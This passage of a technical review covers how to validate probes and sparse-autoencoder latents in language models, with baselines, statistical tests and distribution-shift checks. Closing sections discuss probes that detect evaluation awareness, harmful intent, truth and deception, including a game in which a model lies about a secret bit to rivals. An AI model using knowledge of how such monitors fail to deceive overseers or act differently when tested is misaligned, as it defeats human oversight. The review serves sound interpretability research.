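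*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses another design for labels that change along a sequence, such as whether a running count is odd or even. It gives each sequence the full list of labels from a different sequence, which preserves any pattern that depends on position. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%, so position can't explain the real probes' scores.

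### Networks that have learned nothing

The other approach keeps the real labels and randomises the network's weights. The aim is to find out how much of a score comes from training the model and how much from the input, which even a random network passes on in some form.

Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but untrained layers above them. A linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3% on this version, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer depended less on recognising words. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about part of speech.

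*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. Likewise, an interpretability method that finds a concept in a random network can find one where nothing has been learned.

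To run the test, a researcher randomises the network's weights B times and repeats the probing procedure on each random network. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p = 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. We add 1 because the trained network is one of the 21 being compared. If training had made no difference, each of the 21 would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. The test is valid for any number B of random networks, but a larger B allows a smaller p.

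Correcting for a test of 12 layers lowers the threshold to about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. The test needs fewer random networks if it treats the choice of layer as part of the procedure and compares the trained network's best score across layers with each random network's best score across layers. For a sparse probe, the search for neurons should also be repeated on every random network, because otherwise only the trained network's score benefits from the search.

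*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with this test, each using 100 random networks and dense linear probes.

The first test probed BERT for the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on 1,000 sentences did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were their scores statistically distinguishable from those on random networks. The trained model's advantage did grow in later layers. An average of random word vectors still reflects which words a review contains, so a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews.

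The second concerned part of speech in BERT, with 500 sentences. All trained layers looked good compared with always guessing the most common tag, but only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

In the third comparison, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations on their names. The random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which means that much of the geographic information was present before any layer processed the names. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

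The test measures how much the trained network adds, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about part-of-speech information, much of which is available from the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT adds nothing, since with 1,000 sentences, chance differences could hide a modest advantage.

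The result depends on how the untrained network is made. Randomising all the weights tests what training contributed as a whole, while keeping the trained word vectors, as in the Pythia experiment, tests what the later layers contributed. This difference may explain why the untrained version of ELMo, in which Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors, made random tags easier to learn than the trained version did, while the random copy of GPT-2, in which Li and colleagues did not keep them, made random tags harder to learn. One can also randomise a single block of layers, or use a copy of the model from partway through training.

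None of the three experiments tested sparse probes. A dense probe can recover a word's identity from thousands of random combinations, while a one-neuron probe works only if a single combination happens to separate the classes. Random networks should therefore be an easier baseline for sparse probes to beat, but this may not hold for a property that depends on a few common words. The test is still needed with sparse autoencoders, because they can produce latents that look interpretable even when trained on a random transformer.

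### Random directions and random mixtures

A probe on a trained network can also score higher than one on an untrained network without its neurons being special. If training has spread information about a property throughout a layer, many different directions in the activations may predict it. One check is to compare the chosen neurons with random neurons from the same layer. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, eight random neurons averaged an F1 of 0.755. Another check is to compare the chosen neurons with directions that combine several neurons.

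*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares trained probes with random directions at each layer of six models. The probes distinguish honesty-test prompts from ordinary user conversations. They reached an AUROC of at least 0.7, while the random directions stayed close to 0.5. Random directions average 0.5 whatever the model contains, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and both versions are equally likely to be drawn. The more useful result is the small spread of scores around 0.5, which means that a typical direction doesn't separate the prompts by accident. The comparison still favors the trained probes, because only their directions were fitted to data.

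Gurnee and colleagues compared probes on single neurons with probes on random mixtures of neurons, using the compound words, such as "social security", and layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B. They multiplied each layer's activations by a square matrix of random numbers, which turns every coordinate into a random mixture of all the neurons. They searched the original neurons and the mixtures in the same way. From each set, they took the 100 coordinates with the largest difference in class means, trained a one-coordinate probe on each, and kept the held-out F1 scores of the best 50. They averaged the results for the mixtures over five random matrices. The neurons had higher F1 scores than the mixtures, and probes on several neurons also generally had a lower loss than probes on the same number of mixtures.

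Suppose one of a layer's 8,192 neurons matches the label perfectly, and the others are independent noise of the same variance. Each mixture contains only a small share of the useful neuron, so even the best of 8,192 mixtures would have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the label, compared with 1 for the neuron. Mixtures of real neurons can do much better, because many neurons respond to things related to the label. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that related features in the context improved the mixtures' scores, and that their comparison therefore understates how closely the compounds align with neurons. They also note that the negative examples in this dataset made the classification task easy.

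### What a probe can pass and still be wrong

Each baseline tests a different explanation of a high score:

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe can fit arbitrary labels by recognising words |
| Vectors that depend only on the word | The word alone gives the answer, without context |
| Labels shuffled within each position | The probe only estimates the position |
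| Untrained network | The input gives the answer, and training added nothing |
| Random neurons from the same layer | Any few neurons would do as well |
| Random mixtures of the neurons, with the same search | Any other set of coordinates would do as well |

None of these comparisons rules out a dataset artefact. Suppose that in data like Devbunova's, where the format gave away which prompts were tests, one neuron responds only to that format. A probe on that neuron can't fit random labels for thousands of words, so its selectivity is high. The neuron probably has no equivalent in an untrained network, where no neuron has learned to respond to the format. It also beats random neurons and random mixtures, because it is a single neuron with a clear role. The probe therefore passes every comparison, even though the neuron responds to the format and not to whether a prompt is a test.

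These baselines either remove both the artefact (the format) and the concept (whether the model is being tested) or keep both, so the margin over a baseline can't show whether the artefact or the concept produced it. Random labels are unrelated to either one. Randomising the weights removes whatever the network had learned about them. Random neurons and mixtures use the same examples and labels as the original probe, so the format is just as useful to them.

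Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". In this example, selectivity would be high because the model encodes the format. A better model might even produce a larger margin if it represents the format more cleanly. Similarly, a neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech could beat every baseline in the table. A researcher would have to look at its activations on other kinds of French to distinguish it from a neuron that responds to French in general.

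## Checking what the selected neurons respond to in ordinary text

Examples of the concept are usually far more common in probing datasets than in ordinary text. A neuron can therefore do well on held-out examples, with no overfitting to the training sample, and still fire mostly on other things in ordinary text.

### When the concept is rare

Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of tokens with some property and 2% of tokens without it. In a test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it produces 950 true positives and 20 false positives, for an F1 of 0.96. But if the property occurs only once in 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, a million tokens contain 1,000 positives, and the neuron fires on 950 of them. It also fires on 2% of the other 999,000 tokens, which adds 19,980 false positives. Precision is 950/20,930, or about 4.5%.

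If r is the recall, f is the share of negatives on which the neuron fires, and p is how often the property occurs, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

For the neuron in the example, this gives:

| How often the property occurs | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The neuron behaves identically in every row, and its AUROC would also be the same, so switching from F1 to AUROC doesn't reveal the problem.

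A researcher who knows p can use the formula to correct the precision, but only if the negatives are a large random sample of ordinary text. Even if the neuron fires on none of 1,000 negatives, f could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), so precision could be as low as 24% for a property that occurs once in 1,000 tokens.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether common measures fall when a label covers only part of what a neuron responds to. They took neurons with well-fitting labels and randomly changed half of the positive labels to negative, which should lower any useful score. F1 fell noticeably for 94% of the neurons. AUROC, which they computed by ranking examples by the neuron's activation, as in probing, fell noticeably for only 53%, and the difference of class means did so for 60%. When a concept is rare, the examples that become false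 positives are a tiny share of all the negatives, so measures that average over the negatives hardly change.

In their work on LaTeX properties, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron seems to respond to headings in general.

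The negatives for this property were mostly random tokens from outside the titles, few of which belong to headings. Suppose the opening of a paper has 1,024 tokens, with 15 in the title and 20 in section titles. Section titles then make up only 2% of the tokens outside the title. A neuron that fires on all 35 of these title and section-title tokens and no others would have an F1 of 0.99 in a balanced sample, but only 15 of its activations (43%) would be on the title.

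### Phrases that share neurons

The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found match their labels even less closely. They have near-perfect scores but also fire on unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. One neuron in an early layer of Pythia 70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at three neurons from the same layer that all respond to "social security". Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" nearly perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

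This works if the neurons share "social security" but few other phrases. Suppose each neuron fires at full strength on "social security" and on 1% of other tokens, and the phrase ends at one token in 100,000. A single neuron would have a precision of about 0.1%. If the neurons' other phrases are unrelated, all three fire together on one other token in a million, so requiring all three to fire raises the precision to about 91%. Real neurons fire at varying strengths and probably share some of their other phrases, so the gain would be smaller.

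Phrases are well suited to superposition because two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token position. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that combining tokens into phrases in this way is one of the main functions of the early layers.

For these phrases, the one-neuron probe's near-perfect score is evidence that a single neuron can detect the phrase within the dataset, but the three neurons together are a better candidate for where the model represents it. The dataset gave no reason to prefer three neurons, since one was enough to separate its examples.

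### Neurons for French and Go

Other neurons matched their labels much more closely, including one for French and one for the programming language Go. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations token by token and found that the French neuron fired on French tokens in general, not just nouns, and rarely on anything else.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron in Pythia 1B fired on it only in Go code. A neuron that only recognised words typical of Go couldn't make this distinction. The researchers suggest that such neurons help the model tell apart identical tokens that mean different things in different languages. Removing the neurons harmed the model's predictions mainly in the contexts they respond to.

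Many of the code neurons, however, did not activate on comments, which programmers write in ordinary language. The French neuron also activated on French names in other languages and on other tokens strongly associated with France. These exceptions fit the neurons' apparent roles, but in a mostly English corpus, French names could account for a noticeable share of the French neuron's activations.

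Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic, meaning each responds to a single feature, but say this is extremely difficult to prove. A proof would require an exact definition of French, including whether a French surname in an English sentence counts, and then a search through billions of tokens for exceptions.

Very rare features are the hardest to rule out. If a neuron also responds to something that occurs once in 100 million tokens, a researcher needs about 300 million random tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single occurrence wouldn't visibly change an average or a histogram. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend reading the strongest activations in kinds of text that should contain little French. This can reveal a second feature that the neuron responds to, but it can't prove that there isn't one.

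### Neurons broader or narrower than the label

When a neuron fits its label less well, precision and recall can suggest how the two differ. Gurnee and colleagues examined two such neurons in Pythia 6.9B. The neuron selected for passive verbs, such as "written" in "the letter was written", had high recall and low precision. It fired on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun, as in "the letter written yesterday". The neuron selected for verbs in general had high precision and low recall. It fired on many verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on verb forms that act as adjectives. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model divides language in ways familiar to people.

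Low precision can mean that a neuron represents something broader than the label or that it is polysemantic, so a researcher has to read the false positives to tell which. The passive-verb neuron's false positives were mostly similar constructions. The compound-word neurons all had higher recall than precision too, but their false positives were unrelated phrases.

Lowering the cut-off for a positive prediction raises recall and usually lowers precision, so a neuron whose activations overlap between the two classes can look broad at one cut-off and narrow at another. Balanced class weights, which Gurnee and colleagues used, tend to lower the cut-off when positives are rare. Precision also depends on how common positives are in the dataset, so it is a poor basis for comparing neurons across datasets.

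Neurons that respond to only some of the text a label covers may become more common as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis in online posts. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then have lower recall in the larger model, even if that model represents the property in more detail.

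A similar ambiguity arises when one neuron predicts a property badly but several together predict it well. This may be superposition, as with "social security", or the property may be a union of narrower ones, as a model might represent athletes with a separate neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together. In a union, usually only one sport neuron fires for each athlete, whereas in superposition all the neurons in the group respond to the same phrase.

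This check fails if the property is a combination of others. If a model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for footballers, all three fire for a living female footballer. A three-neuron probe would do well and a one-neuron probe badly, as in superposition. A researcher can tell these cases apart by testing each neuron on examples with only one of the properties, such as male footballers who have died.

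### Average activation by token

An easy first check is to run the model on a large corpus and average the neuron's activation for each vocabulary token. Gurnee and colleagues found this way that most of their athlete neurons responded to a sport in general, not just to its athletes. The probe's score could not have shown this, because all the negative examples were names of other athletes.

The averages hide the effect of context. The Go neuron's average for "return" depends mainly on how much Go code the corpus contains, so separate averages for each kind of text are better. Averages for rare tokens are also unreliable, since a single strong activation can put a token that occurs only three times near the top of the list.

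### The strongest activations

The most common check is to read the 10 or 20 texts that activate a neuron most strongly. These texts can suggest a clear but wrong meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with single coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. These coordinates are not MLP neurons and have less reason to be meaningful individually. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values for coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

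The researchers also tested a random sample of 25 coordinates. For each test, they took the ten sentences that activated the coordinate most from one of four collections of text. Two people labelled the sentences independently, and both found a pattern for 80% of the coordinates, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they also both found one for 82% of random directions, so a clear pattern in the top examples is no evidence that a coordinate is special. Each coordinate had on average about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

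Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by the shape of BERT's vector space. Each collection of text occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and have something in common, whatever the direction represents. The remedy is to check what they have in common across several kinds of text.

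Even within one kind of text, a larger sample can change the result. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the "prime factors" neuron on 300 million tokens, they found many different phrases. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were German words starting with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron responds to German.

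Automated descriptions have similar problems. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on five texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions fit only 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired. (Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall respectively, the reverse of this report's usage, because they treat the description as predicting the neuron.) One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in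 another.

Five random texts are too few to expose such errors. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about every "2001", but "2001" is so rare that five random texts will probably not contain it, and the description gets a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues measured this weakness by randomly doubling the number of positive labels, which makes a label too broad. The correlation between label and activation fell noticeably for nearly all neurons with uniformly sampled texts, but for only 60% when half the texts were top examples.

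Some neurons appear to respond to more than one kind of text despite a high automated score. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma 3 model that scores 0.93 but responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

### The full range of activations

Most of a neuron's activations are weaker than its top examples, and these weaker activations may mean something different. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong forum post, discusses an SAE latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. The post argues that the median text that activates this latent is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automated ratings.

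A reply to the post argues that weak activations matter less, because removing them changes the model's predictions less, and suggests weighting each activation by its size. If a neuron activates at 10 on each of 100 tokens about a bridge and at 0.5 on each of 900 other tokens, the bridge accounts for 10% of the activations by count but 69% when weighted by size. A study can report both figures, since the count is more relevant to someone who treats any activation as a sign of the concept, and the weighted share to someone who wants to know what the neuron mostly contributes to later layers.

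Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that different strengths of activation can go with different topics. They studied coordinates of the hidden vectors between layers, not MLP neurons. For one coordinate in Llama 3.2 3B, they compared science and technology articles from different parts of its activation range. Articles near the average activation were about computer chips. Those near the upper end included business news, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower end touched on sport and war.

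Their evidence that coordinates have several meanings is less convincing. They ranked GPT-2's coordinates by activation on positive film reviews and again on negative ones, and the top 30% of each ranking shared more than 60% of their coordinates. Two random selections of that size would share about 30%, and some of the remaining overlap may come from coordinates that have large values on any text.

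To check a neuron's full activation range, a researcher can divide it into bands, draw the same number of texts from each, and label whether each text contains the concept without seeing the activations. The share of texts that contain the concept in each band shows at which levels the neuron's activation stops indicating the concept, and the number of tokens in each band shows how much of the neuron's activity falls at those levels.

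The check should also include texts that fit the concept but don't activate the neuron. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts using SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that automated tests rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

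People compared 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent with its original examples and judged 79% indistinguishable from them, close to the 83% for texts that had activated it, so poor new texts do not explain the failures. Tian and colleagues had already excluded most latents because they fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples, so the share of unreliable latents among all latents could be quite different. One known cause of such failures is that a general latent, such as one for mathematics, does not fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does.

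### The effect on output words

A neuron's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on which texts are chosen. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. At its final step, the model uses a separate vector u(t) to score each vocabulary token t as the next token. The product u(t)·w therefore shows roughly how much the neuron directly raises or lowers the score of t.

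Gurnee and colleagues examined how neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence affect token scores. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lowered those of most lower-case ones. This is consistent with the neurons helping the model start a new sentence. But the lower-case tokens they raised most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses, where a full stop comes before a name. Reading only the texts with the strongest activations might not have revealed this second use.

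This calculation leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron in Pythia 70M that distinguished German from English with an F1 of 0.97. It directly raised the scores of 188 common German tokens and had almost no effect on 188 common English ones. But they also found neurons in later layers that recognise and continue common German sequences of tokens only when the German neuron is active. A list of the output words that the German neuron raises directly would not show this effect. Such a list may reveal very little about neurons in early layers, whose output passes through many more layers.

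## Testing the probe on data gathered differently

A researcher can check whether a probe relies on an artefact by testing the probe on labelled data from another source, where the artefact no longer correlates with the label. This change in the data is called a distribution shift. The new data might come from another website, cover other topics, or use another language or format.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a simple artefact in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. One SAE latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe used the activations at the last token, and ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's texts in a space. A random split can't expose this problem because it puts the same difference in endings in both the training and test data. The latent would presumably have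 lost most of its advantage on a second collection in which every text ended in a full stop.

A good score on new data rules out only the artefacts that the new data lacks, so the differences between the two sources matter. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) examines how changes of register, specialty and corpus each affect probes that detect true answers to medical questions. A change of register, such as from technical to everyday language, left the probe's direction largely intact. A change of corpus did more damage than a change of register or specialty, even when both corpora consisted of exam questions. Testing the probe only on new specialties within one corpus would therefore have overstated its robustness.

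### Why a failure is hard to interpret

A probe may fail on the new data because it learned an artefact, or because the model encodes the concept differently in the new setting. For example, a neuron could reliably detect French prose and still miss French poetry if the model uses other neurons for poetry.

A probe can fail even when neither of these things has happened. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, a probe for feature 1 can work perfectly on training data where the features always occur alone, then give false positives on new data where the two neighbouring features occur together. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) analyses this kind of failure, where known concepts occur in new combinations. Under superposition, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination.

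Sometimes a probe fails on new data only because its threshold is wrong. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on positive examples and 1 on negative ones, so the probe's threshold is 2. If a new source halves all the activations, every example falls below the threshold and the probe never flags anything, but the AUROC may still be 1. Reporting both accuracy and AUROC exposes this problem.

A researcher can narrow down the explanations by fitting a second probe on the new data alone. If it also fails, the information may not be available to a linear probe in that setting. If it succeeds, the information is available, but the second probe could be exploiting an artefact of its own. Fitting one probe on both sources is more informative, because an artefact of one source doesn't help with the other. A dense probe can still succeed by combining a different artefact from each source. A one-neuron probe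 is much less able to do this, which is an advantage of sparse probes.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

If each SAE latent stands for one concept, a probe on a few relevant latents should generalise well, because it would ignore most of the incidental patterns that a dense probe could pick up. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes have this advantage on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players to spotting front-page headlines.

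Most of their experiments used layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They ran the residual-stream activations at the last token through a ready-made SAE, kept the k latents whose means differed most between the classes, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression on those. They used k = 16 to make the probes easy to interpret and k = 128 to improve performance. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. The competing methods, which used the activations directly, were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

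Comparing the best SAE probe with the best of the other methods on the test data would have rewarded lucky results. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing toolkit, a rule they call the "quiver of arrows":

1. Choose the settings of each method using validation data.
2. From the toolkit without SAE probes, pick the method with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
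3. Repeat step 2 with the SAE probes added to the toolkit.
4. Subtract the first test AUROC from the second.

Adding an SAE probe to the available methods can lower the test score. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.87 on the test data, while the best other method scores 0.90 and 0.89, selecting the method with the highest validation score lowers the test score by 0.02. Including several SAE probes makes it more likely that one is selected because it scored well on the validation data by chance, which Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge could put SAEs at a disadvantage. But SAE probes also did worse on average in direct comparisons.

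With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried three harder conditions:

- **Scarce data.** They trained on between two and 1,024 examples. The rule often picked SAE probes for the smallest training sets, but mainly because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.
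- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, in both the training and test data. The rule picked SAE probes more often at the extremes.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then unreliable too, so they compared a 128-latent probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, though they did better on some individual datasets. The results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar, but Kantamneni and colleagues ran the tests on shifted data only with Gemma.

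### Eight shifted datasets

For the distribution-shift tests, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples from a changed version of that data. Three of the eight datasets used compound words from Gurnee and colleagues ("living room", "social security" and "control group"), with test sentences in another language. Three others covered whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician, and their test examples altered the names or used cartoon characters. The last two, on grammar and logical entailment, used existing test sets designed to be unusually difficult.

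Dense logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probes on the shifted data. The SAE probes may have failed because they relied on spurious latents, which fit the training data through an artefact, or because relevant latents stopped working in the new setting. To find out which, Kantamneni and colleagues chose three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly and took the eight latents with the largest difference of means for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from the texts that activate it, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers then pruned the probes to the latents that o1 ranked highest.

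Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. For politicians, it presumably lowered the AUROC by 0.077. The paper's main text reports an increase of that size, but concludes from it that the task needs all eight latents. The caption of the accompanying plot also lists one dataset that did not improve, which the appendix identifies as the politician dataset.

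The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost. The top latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. The latent responds to the right phrase, so it is not an artefact in the usual sense, but it detects something narrower than the idea of a living room, and the English test data could not have shown this.

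This explanation doesn't account for the latent that o1 ranked last, which was described as responding to laboratory equipment. Its AUROC on the French sentences was 0.648, slightly higher than the living-room latent's. With 300 examples the difference is too small to be meaningful, but it is odd that a latent for laboratory equipment did so well. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that its description may be wrong or that the French test set has an artefact of its own.

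### Using latents to find faults in a dataset

Single latents were useful for checking the datasets themselves. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found the best one-latent probe and had GPT-4o describe the latent. For example, a latent described as responding to strings of numbers distinguished headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.78. Another, described as responding to mathematical and programming notation, scored about 0.99 on each of three datasets for different news categories. The researchers attribute this to differences in text length.

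A strange description doesn't always mean a spurious latent, though. One latent detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99. GPT-4o had described it as responding to names of researchers, but that description was probably wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found mistakes in the labels of CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fired on ungrammatical text, including sentences that CoLA marks as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with CoLA's label on 25% of them. Native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of labels in an earlier study, so the language models were probably wrong about some of the 25%.

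Where the vote and the label disagreed, the single latent matched the vote most often, followed by the 128-latent probe and then dense logistic regression. A plausible reason is that a probe with more weights learns more of the dataset's labelling patterns, including systematic errors. Over all the sentences, the three matched the vote about equally often, so the single latent must have matched it less often than the other two where the vote and the label agreed.

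Logistic regression could find the same faults in the datasets. Among the CoLA sentences labeled grammatical, those it most confidently classified as ungrammatical were mostly ungrammatical. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression probe they had trained to detect ChatGPT's writing on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs still have a practical advantage, because descriptions of many latents are already available online and examining a probe's latents individually can reveal several separate problems.

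### Has later work changed the result?

Earlier research at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a small advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's maximum activation over all tokens in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random selection of their datasets. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every method used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all the tokens. When the researchers added a dense probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so much of their apparent advantage had come from being compared with methods limited to the last token.

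*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing all disagreements between studies to this. The studies also differ in which latents they select, how they combine tokens and which classifier they use, so good results on some tasks don't contradict a small average benefit across many.

Other tests of generalisation have mostly had similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts and tested them on new kinds of prompts. SAE probes did worse than dense ones, which contributed to the team's decision to deprioritise basic SAE research. The two teams overlap, so the confirmation is not fully independent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines whether a model recognises that a question has an answer. Dense probes on the residual stream did better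 than SAE latents within each dataset, and the latents performed inconsistently on other datasets.

Better SAEs have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) presents a training method that substantially improves SAE probes on shifted data, but probes on the original activations still do better. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) tests a new design on the same 113 datasets. The design is only marginally better than existing SAEs there, though it shows clearer gains on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests.

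None of this shows that sparsity itself harms generalisation, because an SAE probe not only uses fewer inputs than a dense one but also takes them from an SAE, which may have lost or mixed up some of the information. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures how well SAEs recover features in artificial data where the true features are known. The latents of the best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974. At least part of the shortfall on language models may therefore come from imperfect SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues did not test probes on a few MLP neurons, so the results for latents may not apply to those probes.

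*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to distrust scores from a single dataset. SAEs whose main components had random, untrained values still did well in sparse probing, presumably because some of their many thousands of latents happen to correlate with any given concept. Such a correlation can be real and hold up in an ordinary held-out test even if the latent has no particular connection to the concept.

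### Truth and deception

Truth is especially hard to isolate because true statements usually differ from false ones in other ways, such as being more familiar and more often said. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even their falsehood probe with about 1,024 neurons, which was 90% accurate, was detecting unexpected completions rather than false ones. Common misconceptions could test this, because the false completion is often the expected one. A probe that detects unexpected completions should get these cases backwards instead of classifying them correctly, as a probe for truth should.

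Negation provides a similar test. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on simple factual statements and tests them on statements containing "not". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on the simple statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This would happen if the probes detected whether two things go together. Such probes would rank "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Japan" because Paris and France are a familiar pair, even though the first statement is false and the second is true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. The scores on simple statements alone would not have shown that the choice of layer mattered.

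An AUROC near 0 shows that the probe still has relevant information and is using it the wrong way round. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examines how this can make a model seem to have hidden the truth. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. If a researcher trains a dense probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe learns. With a rival they are always opposites, so for any such probe

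AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

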